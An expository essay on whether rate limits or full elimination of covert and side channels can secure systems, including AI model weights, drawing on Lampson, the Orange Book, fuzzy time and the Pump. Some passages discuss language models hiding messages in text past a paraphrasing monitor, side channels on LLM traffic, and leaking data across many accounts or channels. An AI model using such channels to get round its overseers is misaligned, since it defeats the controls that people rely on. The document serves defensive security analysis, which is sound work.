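# Bandwidth Limits and Elimination as Security Arguments for AI Systems

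## Slowing a leak and closing a leak

A defender who finds a path along which secrets can leave a computer system can close it or reduce how much gets through. Security engineers have faced this choice for more than fifty years, and it now arises with AI. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. An intruder who reaches such a file still has to copy all of it out at the limited rate. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) had a weaker, trusted language model reword a stronger model's text so that little of any message hidden in the choice of words would survive. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises developers to cap how much each user can do in a day, week or month, to protect against automated, high-volume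 misuse.

None of these measures closes the path, because the server must use the same path to send data to its customers.

### Channels, bits and rates

A channel is any path by which information or influence can pass between parties, whether or not anybody intended it. Engineers measure what passes in bits. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. The rate of a channel is the number of bits that pass per second, or per message. Older security texts call this "bandwidth". Gligor (1993) concedes that this is an abuse of a term from analogue communication in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center. Capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably,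 whatever code the sender uses. A defender can therefore use capacity as a limit without knowing the sender's code, which is usually unknown.

Two kinds of channel come up often, covert channels and side channels. NIST's *covert channel*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the first as an unintended or unauthorised path that two cooperating parties use to pass information against the system's security policy, with one of them sending from inside. A side channel, as defined in NIST's *side channel*, doesn't need a sender inside, because the attacker works out a secret from incidental facts about a running program, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws.

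In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found a side channel in the encrypted traffic between users and 28 commercial language models. An eavesdropper could use the sizes and timing of the data packets to tell whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 per cent of such conversations with no false alarms, even if other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. They tested three countermeasures, all of which made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

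Those countermeasures are examples of limiting, which means lowering the rate or the total of what can pass while the channel stays open. Whatever can still pass afterwards is the residual capacity. Roger and Greenblatt estimated it for their rewording defence. Under the right conditions, the best hiding schemes they could build got no more than about 3 bits through per kilobyte of text, enough to distinguish eight messages. This result is weaker than a proven bound on capacity because it was measured against particular schemes, and a cleverer one might get more through.

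Elimination means changing a system so that nothing the attacker controls affects what the receiver can observe through a given channel. Gligor gives the example of two programs that share a pool of computer memory, where one can signal to the other by using up the pool. Giving each program a fixed share removes that signal but leaves some memory unused.

### What a security argument has to state

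A security argument names an attacker, an asset and a loss, claims that the attacker cannot cause that loss, and lists the assumptions the claim depends on. Without these details, nobody can check the claim that a system is secure.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its full report on measures that include egress limits (limits on outgoing data), contains a fairly complete example of a security claim. The asset is the model weights, and the loss is their theft, which would let the thief run the model on other machines without the company's monitoring and safeguards. The attackers in scope include hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. Employees who have or can request such access are out of scope, as are state programmes that target the company specifically.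 Evidence that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights would therefore not refute the claim, though it would matter to anyone who thought the claim covered such attackers.

The egress-limit part of the argument assumes that the weights are large compared with normal traffic, and that a person or an automated system will spot unusual traffic and block it before the whole file is out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that this was still partly an aspiration, and said it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time".

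The hardware caps in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, are meant to work even if nobody detects an attempted theft. But the standard states that the model must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary; otherwise, the developer needs different controls. The caps must also make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", so somebody still has to decide how long is acceptable.

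One sentence in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) holds the core of the reasoning. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method of attack. This is plainly true, but two things are easy to miss when applying it:

- It concerns a total. A cap on the rate gives a total only after somebody has fixed how long the attacker can keep going.
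- It concerns everything that leaves, by every route. A cap on the network cable does not count a disk in somebody's bag, and Anthropic lists physical theft of devices among the attacks it considered.

Attackers can also compress a model's weights before uploading them, which weakens a defence that relies on the file being large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

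### Lampson's confinement problem

The arguments for closing a channel and for limiting it both appear in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson considers a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator written by a stranger, and has to give it the private data it needs to work.

The borrowed program, which Lampson called the service, can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, in which case the customer has the wrong answers as evidence. It may also pass the customer's data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it cannot send data back to its owner. Lampson wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one written to leak data. He accepted that a confined program might stop working, provided it could not leak.

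He listed the ways out that he could think of and sorted them into three kinds.

- **Storage channels** are places where the service can write and its owner can later read. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious one. A less obvious one is the lock that stops two programs from using the same file at once, since one program can set it and another can test it.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service.
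- **Covert channels**, in Lampson's narrow sense, are effects that nobody meant for communication at all, such as how heavily the program loads the machine. (Later writers use the term more widely, and Gligor counts illicit uses of storage as covert channels too.)

The service's owner must get a copy of the customer's bill, and a free-form bill could carry the customer's data along with the charges. Lampson estimated that if the customer insists on a suitably restricted format, the bill can carry only a few bits, or tens of bits. Reducing that to zero takes much more drastic measures. Whether a few bits matter depends on the data. They can't hold a client list, but a single bit is enough to reveal to the owner whether the customer's company is about to go bankrupt.

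The load on the machine is a noisier signal, because other programs also affect it. Lampson pointed out that information theory still supplies codes that transmit a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the program's effect on the machine is not zero. Added noise can therefore greatly reduce a channel's capacity, but it does not eliminate the channel while any capacity remains, because an attacker with enough time can still use it.

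Lampson's simplest rule for eliminating leaks was total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. It must also keep no memory from one run to the next. The rule is sufficient but, as Lampson noted, quite impractical, because programs constantly call on the supervisor, the part of the system that shares out the machine. Some of those calls happen automatically, for instance when the supervisor moves the program's data in and out of memory.

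So he relaxed the rule to let a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement applies to it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers must find and block every channel that runs through it.

Lampson proposed blocking leaks through the bill and the machine load by masking, which means that the customer, rather than the service, determines what goes into the channel. Customers can write their own bills if the vendor publishes its prices. The customer computes the charge from them, and the service can refuse the job if the sum is wrong, as with industrial purchase orders. The owner then learns nothing from the bill except what the customer chose to put in it.

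Masking the load also requires a rule called enforcement. The customer specifies how the program should appear to use the machine, and the supervisor makes the program conform by slowing it down or generating dummy disk activity. An observer learns nothing from watching if the supervisor holds the program to a pattern that does not depend on the private data, but still learns something, more slowly, if the supervisor only adds occasional delays. Because delays can be used in either way, a defender who says only "we add delays" has not shown whether the leak is closed or just slowed.

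Lampson thought enforcement was conceptually straightforward but might take a lot of resources. For a customer "willing to accept some amount of leakage", he suggested the less demanding alternative of bounding the capacity of the covert channels. He gave no other argument for limiting leaks, and he did not discuss how a customer should decide how much leakage to accept, which is harder than it may seem.

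### How each argument goes wrong

A limit can work exactly as specified and still be far too loose, because whether a leak rate is safe depends on the asset being protected. Gligor judged a leak of 10,000 bits per second negligible for a large archive of satellite images of crops, but a leak of 0.1 bits per second would reveal a 64-bit encryption key in under eleven minutes.

A limit can also fail by counting the wrong thing, such as each account's use when the total across accounts is what matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so even a strict cap on each account could allow a very large total.

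Elimination fails when there is a channel that nobody listed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a sandbox, which restricts what an AI agent can reach, worked as designed while files left through an approved destination. This was a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, a modern counterpart of the bill. The encryption in the traffic that McDonald and Bar Or studied also worked and hid the words, but the packet sizes were a different channel. Lampson admitted that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he treated his own list as complete only for the sake of argument.

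A defender can calculate whether a bandwidth limit is too loose from the size of the asset and an estimate of how long an attack might last. An overlooked channel is harder to catch because the defender's analysis doesn't include it. In the sandbox case, Anthropic learned of the channel from an outside party. Bandwidth limits are also vulnerable to overlooked channels, since a cap on one link has no effect on a path around it. But on the link the cap covers, the defender only has to measure how much data goes through, however the attacker has disguised it.

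For most AI systems, eliminating the channel entirely would cut off the people the system serves, so limiting its bandwidth is often the only security argument available. When does that limit make the system meaningfully safer, rather than only postponing the same loss?

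## How much an attacker needs to get through

A limit on a channel buys time, and a simple division gives a first estimate of how much:

time to loss = size of the asset ÷ usable rate

Suppose a defender limits a channel to one bit per second. An attacker can then send out a yes-or-no answer in one second, a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, and a one-terabyte file of model weights, which is eight trillion bits, in about 250,000 years. The limit does nothing to protect the answer and almost nothing to protect the key, but it protects the weights as well as closing the channel would.

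Size means the number of bits the attacker still needs, which can be well below the size of the file. Model weights can be compressed, and an attacker who has all but 30 bits of a key can find the rest by trying about a billion combinations offline. Dividing size by bandwidth also treats the loss as all or nothing. This is roughly right for a key, since an attacker with half of a 256-bit key still faces far more combinations than any computer can try, but it is wrong for a client list, where leaking even one name does harm.

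The usable rate is the rate at which data reaches the attacker after errors and interruptions. Gligor reports that other programs on the same machine can cut a covert channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent. But in his guide he tells analysts to ignore this interference, because it varies with the machine and its load, and to calculate the rate as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves.

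### Capacity

The safest rate to put into the division is the channel's capacity. Security models of the 1980s could show that information flowed from one user to another, but not how fast. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, took a measure of speed from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, write it for a channel whose symbols can take different lengths of time:

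C = max [ H(X) − H(X|Y) ] / E(T)

X is the symbol the sender puts in, and Y is what the receiver observes. H(X), the entropy of X, measures in bits how uncertain the receiver is about X before observing Y. It equals the negative of the sum, over all possible symbols, of each symbol's probability times the base-two logarithm of that probability. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

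H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. It is zero on a noiseless channel and equals H(X) when Y is independent of X, in which case no information gets through. The difference, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the information that passes each time the sender uses the channel. Dividing it by E(T), the average time per symbol, gives the rate.

The "max" is there because the sender decides how often to use each symbol. In a noiseless channel with two symbols, one lasting one second and the other two, a sender who uses them equally often sends one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.667 bits per second. A sender who uses the short symbol about 62 per cent of the time sends slightly less information per symbol but saves enough time to reach 0.694 bits per second, which is the capacity. An analyst who assumed equal use would underestimate the capacity by about 4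 per cent.

Noise is harder to estimate because it often comes from other users, so a channel's capacity can depend on what is assumed about them. Millen gives the example of a machine with a single switch that every user's input flips. The receiver can see only the switch's position. If the receiver knows how many times the other users have flipped it, the sender can pass one bit per look. If the receiver knows nothing about the other users' inputs, and they are as likely to have flipped it an odd number of times as an even number, the capacity is zero.

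Millen contrasts this with non-interference, a formal version of elimination that requires the receiver to see exactly what it would have seen if the sender had done nothing. The switch fails this requirement even when its capacity is zero, so Millen calls non-interference pessimistic. A defender may want that pessimism, since an attacker who controls the other users can remove the noise.

Official guidance still includes estimating how much a channel could leak. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, asks organisations to identify potential covert channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. But even an exact bandwidth figure can be misleading when the secret is short.

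### A leak through a channel with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes one tick (their unit of time), the second takes two, the third four, and the nth takes 2^(n−1). Sending n bits therefore takes 2^n − 1 ticks.

The formula above assumes that a symbol takes the same time whenever the sender uses it, so this channel needs Shannon's original definition of capacity. That definition takes the base-two logarithm of the number of different messages that fit into a given time, divides it by that time, and finds the limit as the time grows. Here the ratio is n / (2^n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, yet it delivers a four-bit message in 15 ticks without an error.

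If a tick is one second, ten bits take 17 minutes, 20 bits take 12 days and 30 bits take 34 years. An attacker will not get a 256-bit key through the channel, but needs only about 16 seconds to learn which of 16 companies a client is about to buy.

A login page that doubles the waiting time after each wrong password slows down in the same way. Moskowitz and Kang add a simpler case, a channel that passes 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterward, which also has zero capacity. Gligor's guide calls a channel that carries a fixed amount of data and then disappears "transient". He writes that an analyst has to consider transient channels if they can carry a lot of data, even though rate calculations normally apply only to channels that can keep going.

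Capacity misses these leaks because it is a long-run figure. Moskowitz and Kang consider it adequate for very long files sent over a long period. For short secrets they propose a small message criterion, which states what leakage the defender will tolerate in three terms:

- the length of the message in bits
- the time it takes to get through
- its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives

A defender might decide, for instance, that no ten-bit message may get out within a week with more than 60 per cent of its bits correct. The limit includes fidelity (the share of bits that are correct) because a garbled message may be harmless below some threshold, which the defender has to specify.

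Moskowitz and Kang want analysts to use the criterion together with capacity. Neither is enough alone. For example, a channel that passes nothing for eight days and then runs at a gigabit per second would satisfy the ten-bit rule in the last paragraph, and only a measure of its long-run rate would show the problem.

The paper leaves the numbers to whoever designs the system, and suggests tightening them as the secrets become more sensitive. That is reasonable, but it means a defender can't use the criterion to work out how much leakage is acceptable.

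### Fixed and continuous sources

Which of the two measures matters more depends on what the system holds. *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) divides secure systems into two classes. A fixed-source system depends on a small, unchanging secret, such as an encryption or private signing key, and fails once that secret has leaked. A continuous-source system produces sensitive information faster than a slow leak can transmit it, and by the time enough has leaked, the information no longer matters. Carrara's examples of continuous sources include governments that declassify documents after a set period and companies that will publish their secrets anyway in patent filings.

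Capacity is a suitable measure for continuous sources because the defender can compare it with the rate at which leakage becomes harmful. For fixed sources, Carrara recommends the small message criterion but notes that there is no agreed metric for their risk.

The continuous class is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program leaking data from inside a system can choose what to send. A service may generate gigabytes of confidential text an hour, far more than a slow channel could carry, but the program could still leak the one sentence that matters. A system belongs in this class only if any small part of its output could leak by itself without doing serious damage.

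Model weights fit neither description neatly. They are a fixed secret, but an enormous one, and they lose value as better models appear. What matters for them is whether the theft would take longer than the weights stay worth stealing. Turning the division round gives the highest rate a defender can tolerate:

highest tolerable rate = size of the asset ÷ its useful life

This also shows what a defender can do when the limit cannot go any lower. Replacing a 256-bit key every hour means that an attacker has to extract the whole key within the hour, which is impossible below about 0.07 bits per second. With a key that stays in use for ten years, the attacker can succeed at a rate almost 90,000 times lower. (Replacement protects only what the new key protects. An attacker who recorded last year's messages can still read them with last year's key.)

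### Average leaks and single guesses

The quantity H(X) − H(X|Y) is an average, so it can be small even when a rare output reveals a lot about X. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average is appropriate for many uses of a channel, but not for an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs.

In 2009, Geoffrey Smith showed how misleading the average can be. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his argument, which compares two short programs that handle the same secret, for example a random 256-bit key.

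- The first program checks the last three bits of the key. If all three are zero, it publishes the entire key. Otherwise it publishes the number 1.
- The second program always publishes the last 33 bits of the key.

The second program leaks slightly more on average, 33 bits against about 32.2, but the first reveals the whole key one time in eight. An attacker who has watched the second program still has to guess 223 bits, with about a 1 in 10^67 chance of getting them right in one try.

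Smith proposed measuring the threat directly, using the probability that an attacker's best single guess at the secret is right. This probability is called the secret's vulnerability. The secret's min-entropy, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by the vulnerability, and Smith defined the leak as the drop in min-entropy. By this measure, the first program leaks about 253 bits and the second still leaks 33.

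The difference matters even before anything leaks. Suppose half of all users choose the same password and the other half choose a random 256-bit string. A user's password then has about 129 bits of entropy, but an attacker who tries the common password first is right half the time.

Defenders can also enforce a limit on Smith's measure. If the secret is uniformly random and completely determines the output, the leak in bits is the base-two logarithm of the number of different outputs the program could produce. The first program could produce more than 2^253 different outputs. Capping its total output at 33 bits would have prevented it from publishing the key, but the program would have satisfied a rule that it leak no more than 33 bits on average.

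If at most b bits can leak, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises by a factor of at most 2^b. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a theorem that gives similar bounds for other measures of an attacker's success, such as guessing correctly within three tries. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) builds on Smith's approach with a method for proving, from a program's source code, how much attackers with various aims can gain.

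How well a bandwidth limit protects a secret depends on how hard the secret is to guess without any leak. Ten leaked bits can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing it by 1,024. For a 256-bit key the chance is still negligible, but for a four-digit PIN it rises from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

Noise widens the gap between capacity and the risk from a single guess. A channel that carries one bit at a time and gets it wrong a quarter of the time has a capacity of about 0.19 bits per use. With one use of it, an attacker who could otherwise only toss a coin for a yes-or-no answer is right 75 per cent of the time. By Smith's measure that is a leak of about 0.58 bits, about three times the capacity. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) explains that capacity measures reliable communication, while an attacker gains from any improvement in guessing. The capacity of a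 side channel is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on what it leaks.

### Adding channels together

An attacker may also have more than one channel. Gligor's guide calls channels aggregated when a sender and receiver use them as a group. They can use several channels in parallel, and an analyst can approximate the total rate by adding up the individual rates. They can also use channels in series, where the sender sets several signals before handing over to the receiver, which avoids switching back and forth for every bit.

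Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, studied channels combined in series and in parallel in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of the Unix operating system. Channels in series carry more than any one of them. Channels in parallel carry at most the sum of their rates, so a defender can safely use that sum as an upper bound. The total can be lower because the channels depend on one another. In one of Shieh's models, a single request checks three shared resources in order and stops at the first failure. The receiver can distinguish only four outcomes, not the eight that three independent signals would give, so the request carries two bits instead of three.

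According to Gligor, the American evaluation criteria of the period neither required nor recommended that covert channel analysis consider the channels' combined bandwidth, and left that to a threat analysis of the place where the system would run. A system whose channels were all slow could therefore have a high combined bandwidth that nobody had calculated.

If an AI provider sets its limits per account, per session or per machine, an attacker with n of them can send data at n times the limit. A thousand machines limited to one bit per second each can leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second if they share the work, and a terabyte in about 250 years instead of 250,000. Using many copies weakens delays that grow with use even more. In Moskowitz and Kang's slowing channel, the first bit takes only one tick, so 256 fresh copies of the channel would carry a whole key in one tick. A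 doubling delay protects the key only if the delay depends on the total sent across all copies.

A defender therefore has to measure at a point that all the routes pass through, or cap the number of routes. A cap is realistic for machines in a data centre, because an intruder cannot easily add more. It is much less realistic for customer accounts, as Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests. For queries, a privacy budget can cap the total information revealed, however long the attacker keeps asking.

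### Four assets under one limit

The table applies both divisions to four assets, using assumed round figures for their sizes and useful lives. A fine-tuning adapter is a small file of changes that fits a general model to a particular task, and a thief also needs the general model to use it. Each rate is the total across all channels. If an attacker can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the tolerable rate for the weights also falls to a quarter.

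To protect the single decision, the defender would have to keep the total below one bit a day, which no service that answers questions can do. Protecting such a secret requires elimination or keeping it out of the system. At 1,000 bits per second, the adapter is the only asset for which the outcome is uncertain. Stealing it would take nine days, which is long enough to stop the theft, but only if somebody notices it.

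| Asset | Assumed size | Assumed useful life | Total rate must stay below | Effect of a limit of 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no decision | 1 bit | 1 day | 1 bit per day | None: the answer is out in a thousandth of a second |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 30 days, then replaced | About 1 bit every 3 hours | None: the key is out in about a quarter of a second |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 100 megabytes | 1 year | About 25 bits per second | Theft takes about 9 days |
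| Full model weights | 1 terabyte | 2 years | About 127,000 bits per second | Theft takes about 250 years, far beyond the useful life |

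## Delay and noise in high-security computers

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department made limiting part of its official policy on covert channels. It wanted multilevel systems, which are computers that hold both secret and unclassified data and serve users with different clearances. Access controls stop a user with a low clearance from opening a secret file, but a Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden code, can still read the file while a cleared user runs it and then signal the contents to a program at a lower level. Writers usually call the sending program High and the receiving program Low.

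### The Orange Book thresholds

The department graded computers against its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three rates and the reasons for them.

- **Above 100 bits per second**, a channel counts as high-bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally put it out.
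- **Below 1 bit per second**, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Every multilevel system had slow channels built deep into its design, and reducing them further could be very costly.
- **Above 0.1 bits per second**, the system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond to it.

The first of these reasons depends on the speed of terminals, the second on the cost of doing better, and none on the secret being protected. A channel just under 0.1 bits per second, which nobody has to audit, can leak about a kilobyte a day, enough for several passwords or a short memo. Gligor concedes in his official guide that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". He wanted each site to set its own limits after analysing the threat, and advised manufacturers to build in delays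 that administrators could adjust. For a 64-bit key that stays in use for an eight-hour session, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

The grade a manufacturer wanted determined how closely it had to look for covert channels. Class B1 systems could be multilevel without any covert channel analysis. For B2, the manufacturer had to search for storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can check. B3 also required a search for timing channels, in which the receiver measures how long something takes. A1, the highest class, also required formal (mathematical) methods, although Proctor and Neumann write in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that these tend to miss timing channels.

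Proctor and Neumann describe 1 bit per second as a binding limit on storage channels from B2 upward. Gligor's guide, which quotes the requirements, treats the limit as a recommendation. Manufacturers had to find the channels, estimate their rates, document them and make it possible to audit their use, but a system with a faster channel could still pass.

The engineers of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, worked out their own rules while seeking a B2 rating. In *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal bulletin, Loepere (1984) told them to remove or slow any channel above 100 bits per second. They could instead audit a channel between 10 and 100 bits per second, describe one between 1 and 10 in the security administrator's manual, and ignore anything slower. A channel that leaked a 256-bit key in under a minute could therefore stay in the system if the engineers described it in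 the manual.

### Slower symbols

Moskowitz and Kang point out that a defender can lower capacity, max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T), in two ways. The defender can raise E(T), the average time per symbol, or add noise, which raises H(X|Y), the receiver's remaining uncertainty.

Slowing the whole system would also slow legitimate users, so designers look for delays that those users will seldom encounter. Many storage channels work by exhausting a shared resource. For example, High either fills a disk or leaves room, and Low requests space to see whether the request fails. Gligor recommends delaying only the error message, because legitimate programs rarely run out of space. Loepere accepted this kind of delay if it covers every case that could carry a signal, those cases are rare, and the rest of the system does not slow down.

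The delay may achieve less than it seems, because a sender can use the slow symbol less often. Suppose a failed request takes ten seconds and a successful one takes 0.02 seconds. A sender who uses both equally often sends 0.2 bits per second. Using the slow one less often can raise the rate to the channel's capacity of about 0.67 bits per second, more than three times as much. Gligor therefore prefers Millen's method of calculating capacity to a simpler formula that assumes equal use. He warns that the two can differ significantly when a designer has delayed only some of a channel's operations.

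Delay is a poor remedy when a channel uses something that ordinary programs do constantly, such as starting other programs. Most systems of the time numbered programs in the order they started, so Low could tell from a gap in the numbers that High had started one. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. He recommends assigning the numbers at random, which adds noise with almost no effect on performance.

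### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation developed fuzzy time, a more ambitious form of noise, for the VAX security kernel. The kernel runs several virtual computers on one machine, and the company designed it to meet the A1 requirements.

Hu's main concern was fast timing channels in the hardware. On a machine with several processors, the processors share a connection to memory called a bus. If High floods the bus with requests, Low's requests take longer. *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (Gray, 1993) puts the rate of this channel at more than 1,000 bits per second.

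Low needs a clock to detect the difference. Under fuzzy time, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock, including timer signals and disk-completion notices, and delivers them in batches at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. Low then gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000, and High cannot determine when each reading begins or ends. Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the channel to below 10 bits per second and used 5 to 6 per cent of processor time.

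Gray asked how Hu's team had arrived at 10 bits per second. They had written a sending program and a receiving program, run them on the real system and measured the speed. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the capacity. Hu's team believed that calculating the capacity was intractable, and Gray tried to calculate it and failed. Even a tenth of a second of sending allows 2^100 different input sequences, far too many to search for the mix that carries the most information.

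In *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, Trostle (1993) predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second in a model with the same 20-millisecond average. That is five times Hu's figure and 50 times the rate that the Orange Book gives as acceptable in most settings. Trostle suggested ways to close or reduce such channels, including redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next.

Fuzzy time also has drawbacks that measuring processor time doesn't capture. Programs lose access to an accurate clock, which may make fuzzy time unsuitable for real-time systems. Requests to disks and other devices wait for a tick on the way out and on the way back, and Gray found no analysis of how much this slows responses. The kernel also needs many random numbers, and its designers accepted lower-quality ones to get enough, although an attacker who can predict the ticks can undo much of the protection.

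Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning, in which the bus switches at random between a secure mode and an insecure one. Programs keep an accurate clock. Designers can use the mechanism either to limit this particular channel or to close it completely, and they can calculate how much capacity they remove for a given loss of speed.

### The Pump

A system that sends data only upward, from Low to High, can still leak information downward through acknowledgements. Low cannot safely delete its copy of a message until it receives confirmation that the message has arrived. If High controls when that confirmation is sent, it can use the timing to signal to Low. A defender could cap the rate of acknowledgements to meet the Orange Book figures, but this would severely slow all legitimate traffic.

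In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) put a trusted device with a buffer between Low and High. The Pump stores Low's message, acknowledges it and delivers it to High separately. While the buffer has room, High cannot directly control when the Pump sends an acknowledgement. But if the buffer fills up, the Pump cannot accept another message until High takes one out, so High controls the timing again.

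The Pump therefore delays its acknowledgements by random amounts, and adjusts the average delay to match how quickly High has recently accepted messages. Low then sends messages about as fast as High can accept them, so the buffer seldom fills. This barely slows honest users, since Low could not have sent messages faster than High accepted them for long anyway. A Trojan horse that stalls to signal raises the average delay, which also slows its later signals.

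The random delay has no fixed maximum in the basic design. If it did, High could signal Low by waiting longer than the maximum, because the random delay could not explain the extra wait. In practice the Pump needs a time limit so that no message waits forever, but designers can make it very long.

Kang and Moskowitz conclude that a buffer holding n messages cuts the worst-case capacity by a factor of at least n. If an acknowledgement takes at least ten milliseconds, the worst-case capacity without added noise is 100 bits per second. A buffer of 100 messages would lower that from the top Orange Book threshold to the middle one, 1 bit per second. The argument is not a complete proof, because Kang and Moskowitz gave only qualitative reasons why the same limit should hold for an attacker who signals by changing the average delay.

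Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), a group that included both of the Pump's inventors, still described it as a standard way to mitigate this kind of channel.

### The price of noise in a shared database

The Pump does little harm to performance because it slows Low down only as much as High would have anyway. Moskowitz and Kang also worked through a case in which noise does a lot of harm, using a database that keeps copies of low-level records at higher levels. When Low wants to change a record, the users who hold the copies vote. The change goes through, or commits, only if all of them agree. Otherwise it aborts.

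High can signal to Low by agreeing to or refusing a change. Low sees only the result of the vote, so refusals by other users act as noise. The system can add noise by raising p, the probability that each user aborts a change at random. With 13 other users, High's agreement leads to a commit with probability (1 − p)^13. When no Trojan horse is present, each of the 15 users, including High and Low, aborts with probability p, so an honest change takes an average of 1/(1 − p)^15 attempts.

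The table gives the results, assuming that each attempt takes one tick.

| Probability that each user aborts | Capacity, bits per tick | Mean wait for a commit, ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.147 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 211 |

If a tick is one second, raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the time an attacker needs to leak a 256-bit key from half an hour to about 14 hours. It also increases an honest user's average wait for each change from five seconds to three and a half minutes. Few organisations would accept a database that slow to delay the theft of a key by less than a day.

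Adding a little noise reduces capacity by a larger factor than it lengthens the wait, but adding more eventually does the opposite. Raising the probability of a random abort from 0 to 0.1 cuts capacity almost sevenfold and makes the wait about five times as long. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts capacity by a factor of about 29 but makes the wait 43 times as long. Keeping the probability at 0.1 and making every vote take 29 times as long would reduce capacity by the same amount, with a shorter wait for honest users.

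These figures cover only long-run capacity. Moskowitz and Kang did not test the database against their small message criterion.

### Limiting the total with predictions

With fuzzy time or the Pump, the total information an attacker can extract keeps growing in proportion to time. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced a way to limit the total leaked through timing. Its method places a mitigator between a service and anyone who can observe the service's outputs. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at the predicted time, holding it until then if it is ready early.

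While the predictions hold, an observer learns nothing from the timing except the number of outputs. If an output is late, the observer can see that the prediction failed. The mitigator then switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the time it allows. This keeps the number of failures small. A mitigator that starts by allowing one second needs nine doublings to exceed 300 seconds.

Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to services that answer requests from many clients, such as websites. They proved this bound:

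total leak in bits ≤ log(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log(T + 1) + 1]

M is the number of requests, R is the number of request types and T is the running time. The logarithms are base two. The grace allowance, l, is the number of failed predictions a type of request can have before failures among the other types slow it down too.

The bound grows very slowly. With T counted in seconds, a service that has one type of request and receives one request a second can leak at most about 645 bits in its first year and about 825 bits in ten years. A channel running at 0.1 bits per second could leak about 3 million bits in one year and 32 million in ten.

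The result depends on several assumptions:

- The arrival times and types of the requests are public, and the mitigator uses only public information to set its schedule.
- Each request produces one output.
- The mitigator can hold every output until the scheduled moment.
- The attacker learns only from timing. What an answer contains, and how long it is, can leak just as much as before.

If there is a maximum time for any answer, it can replace T in the formula. The bound then grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues assumed a maximum of 300 seconds, the default timeout of a web browser, and tested the method on a web page that triggered 49 requests. Sorting these into seven types made the page load about 30 per cent more slowly and kept the bound below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. At the same settings, 10 billion requests would only double the bound.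 Sorting them into two types lowered the bound further, but the page took almost three times as long to load.

The bound comes from counting the timing patterns an observer could see, so it limits both the average leak and what an attacker can gain in a single guess. But 850 bits is still enough to reveal three 256-bit keys. The method also doesn't spread the leak evenly across users, since a user whose request takes far longer than everyone else's may be the one who causes a visible failure.

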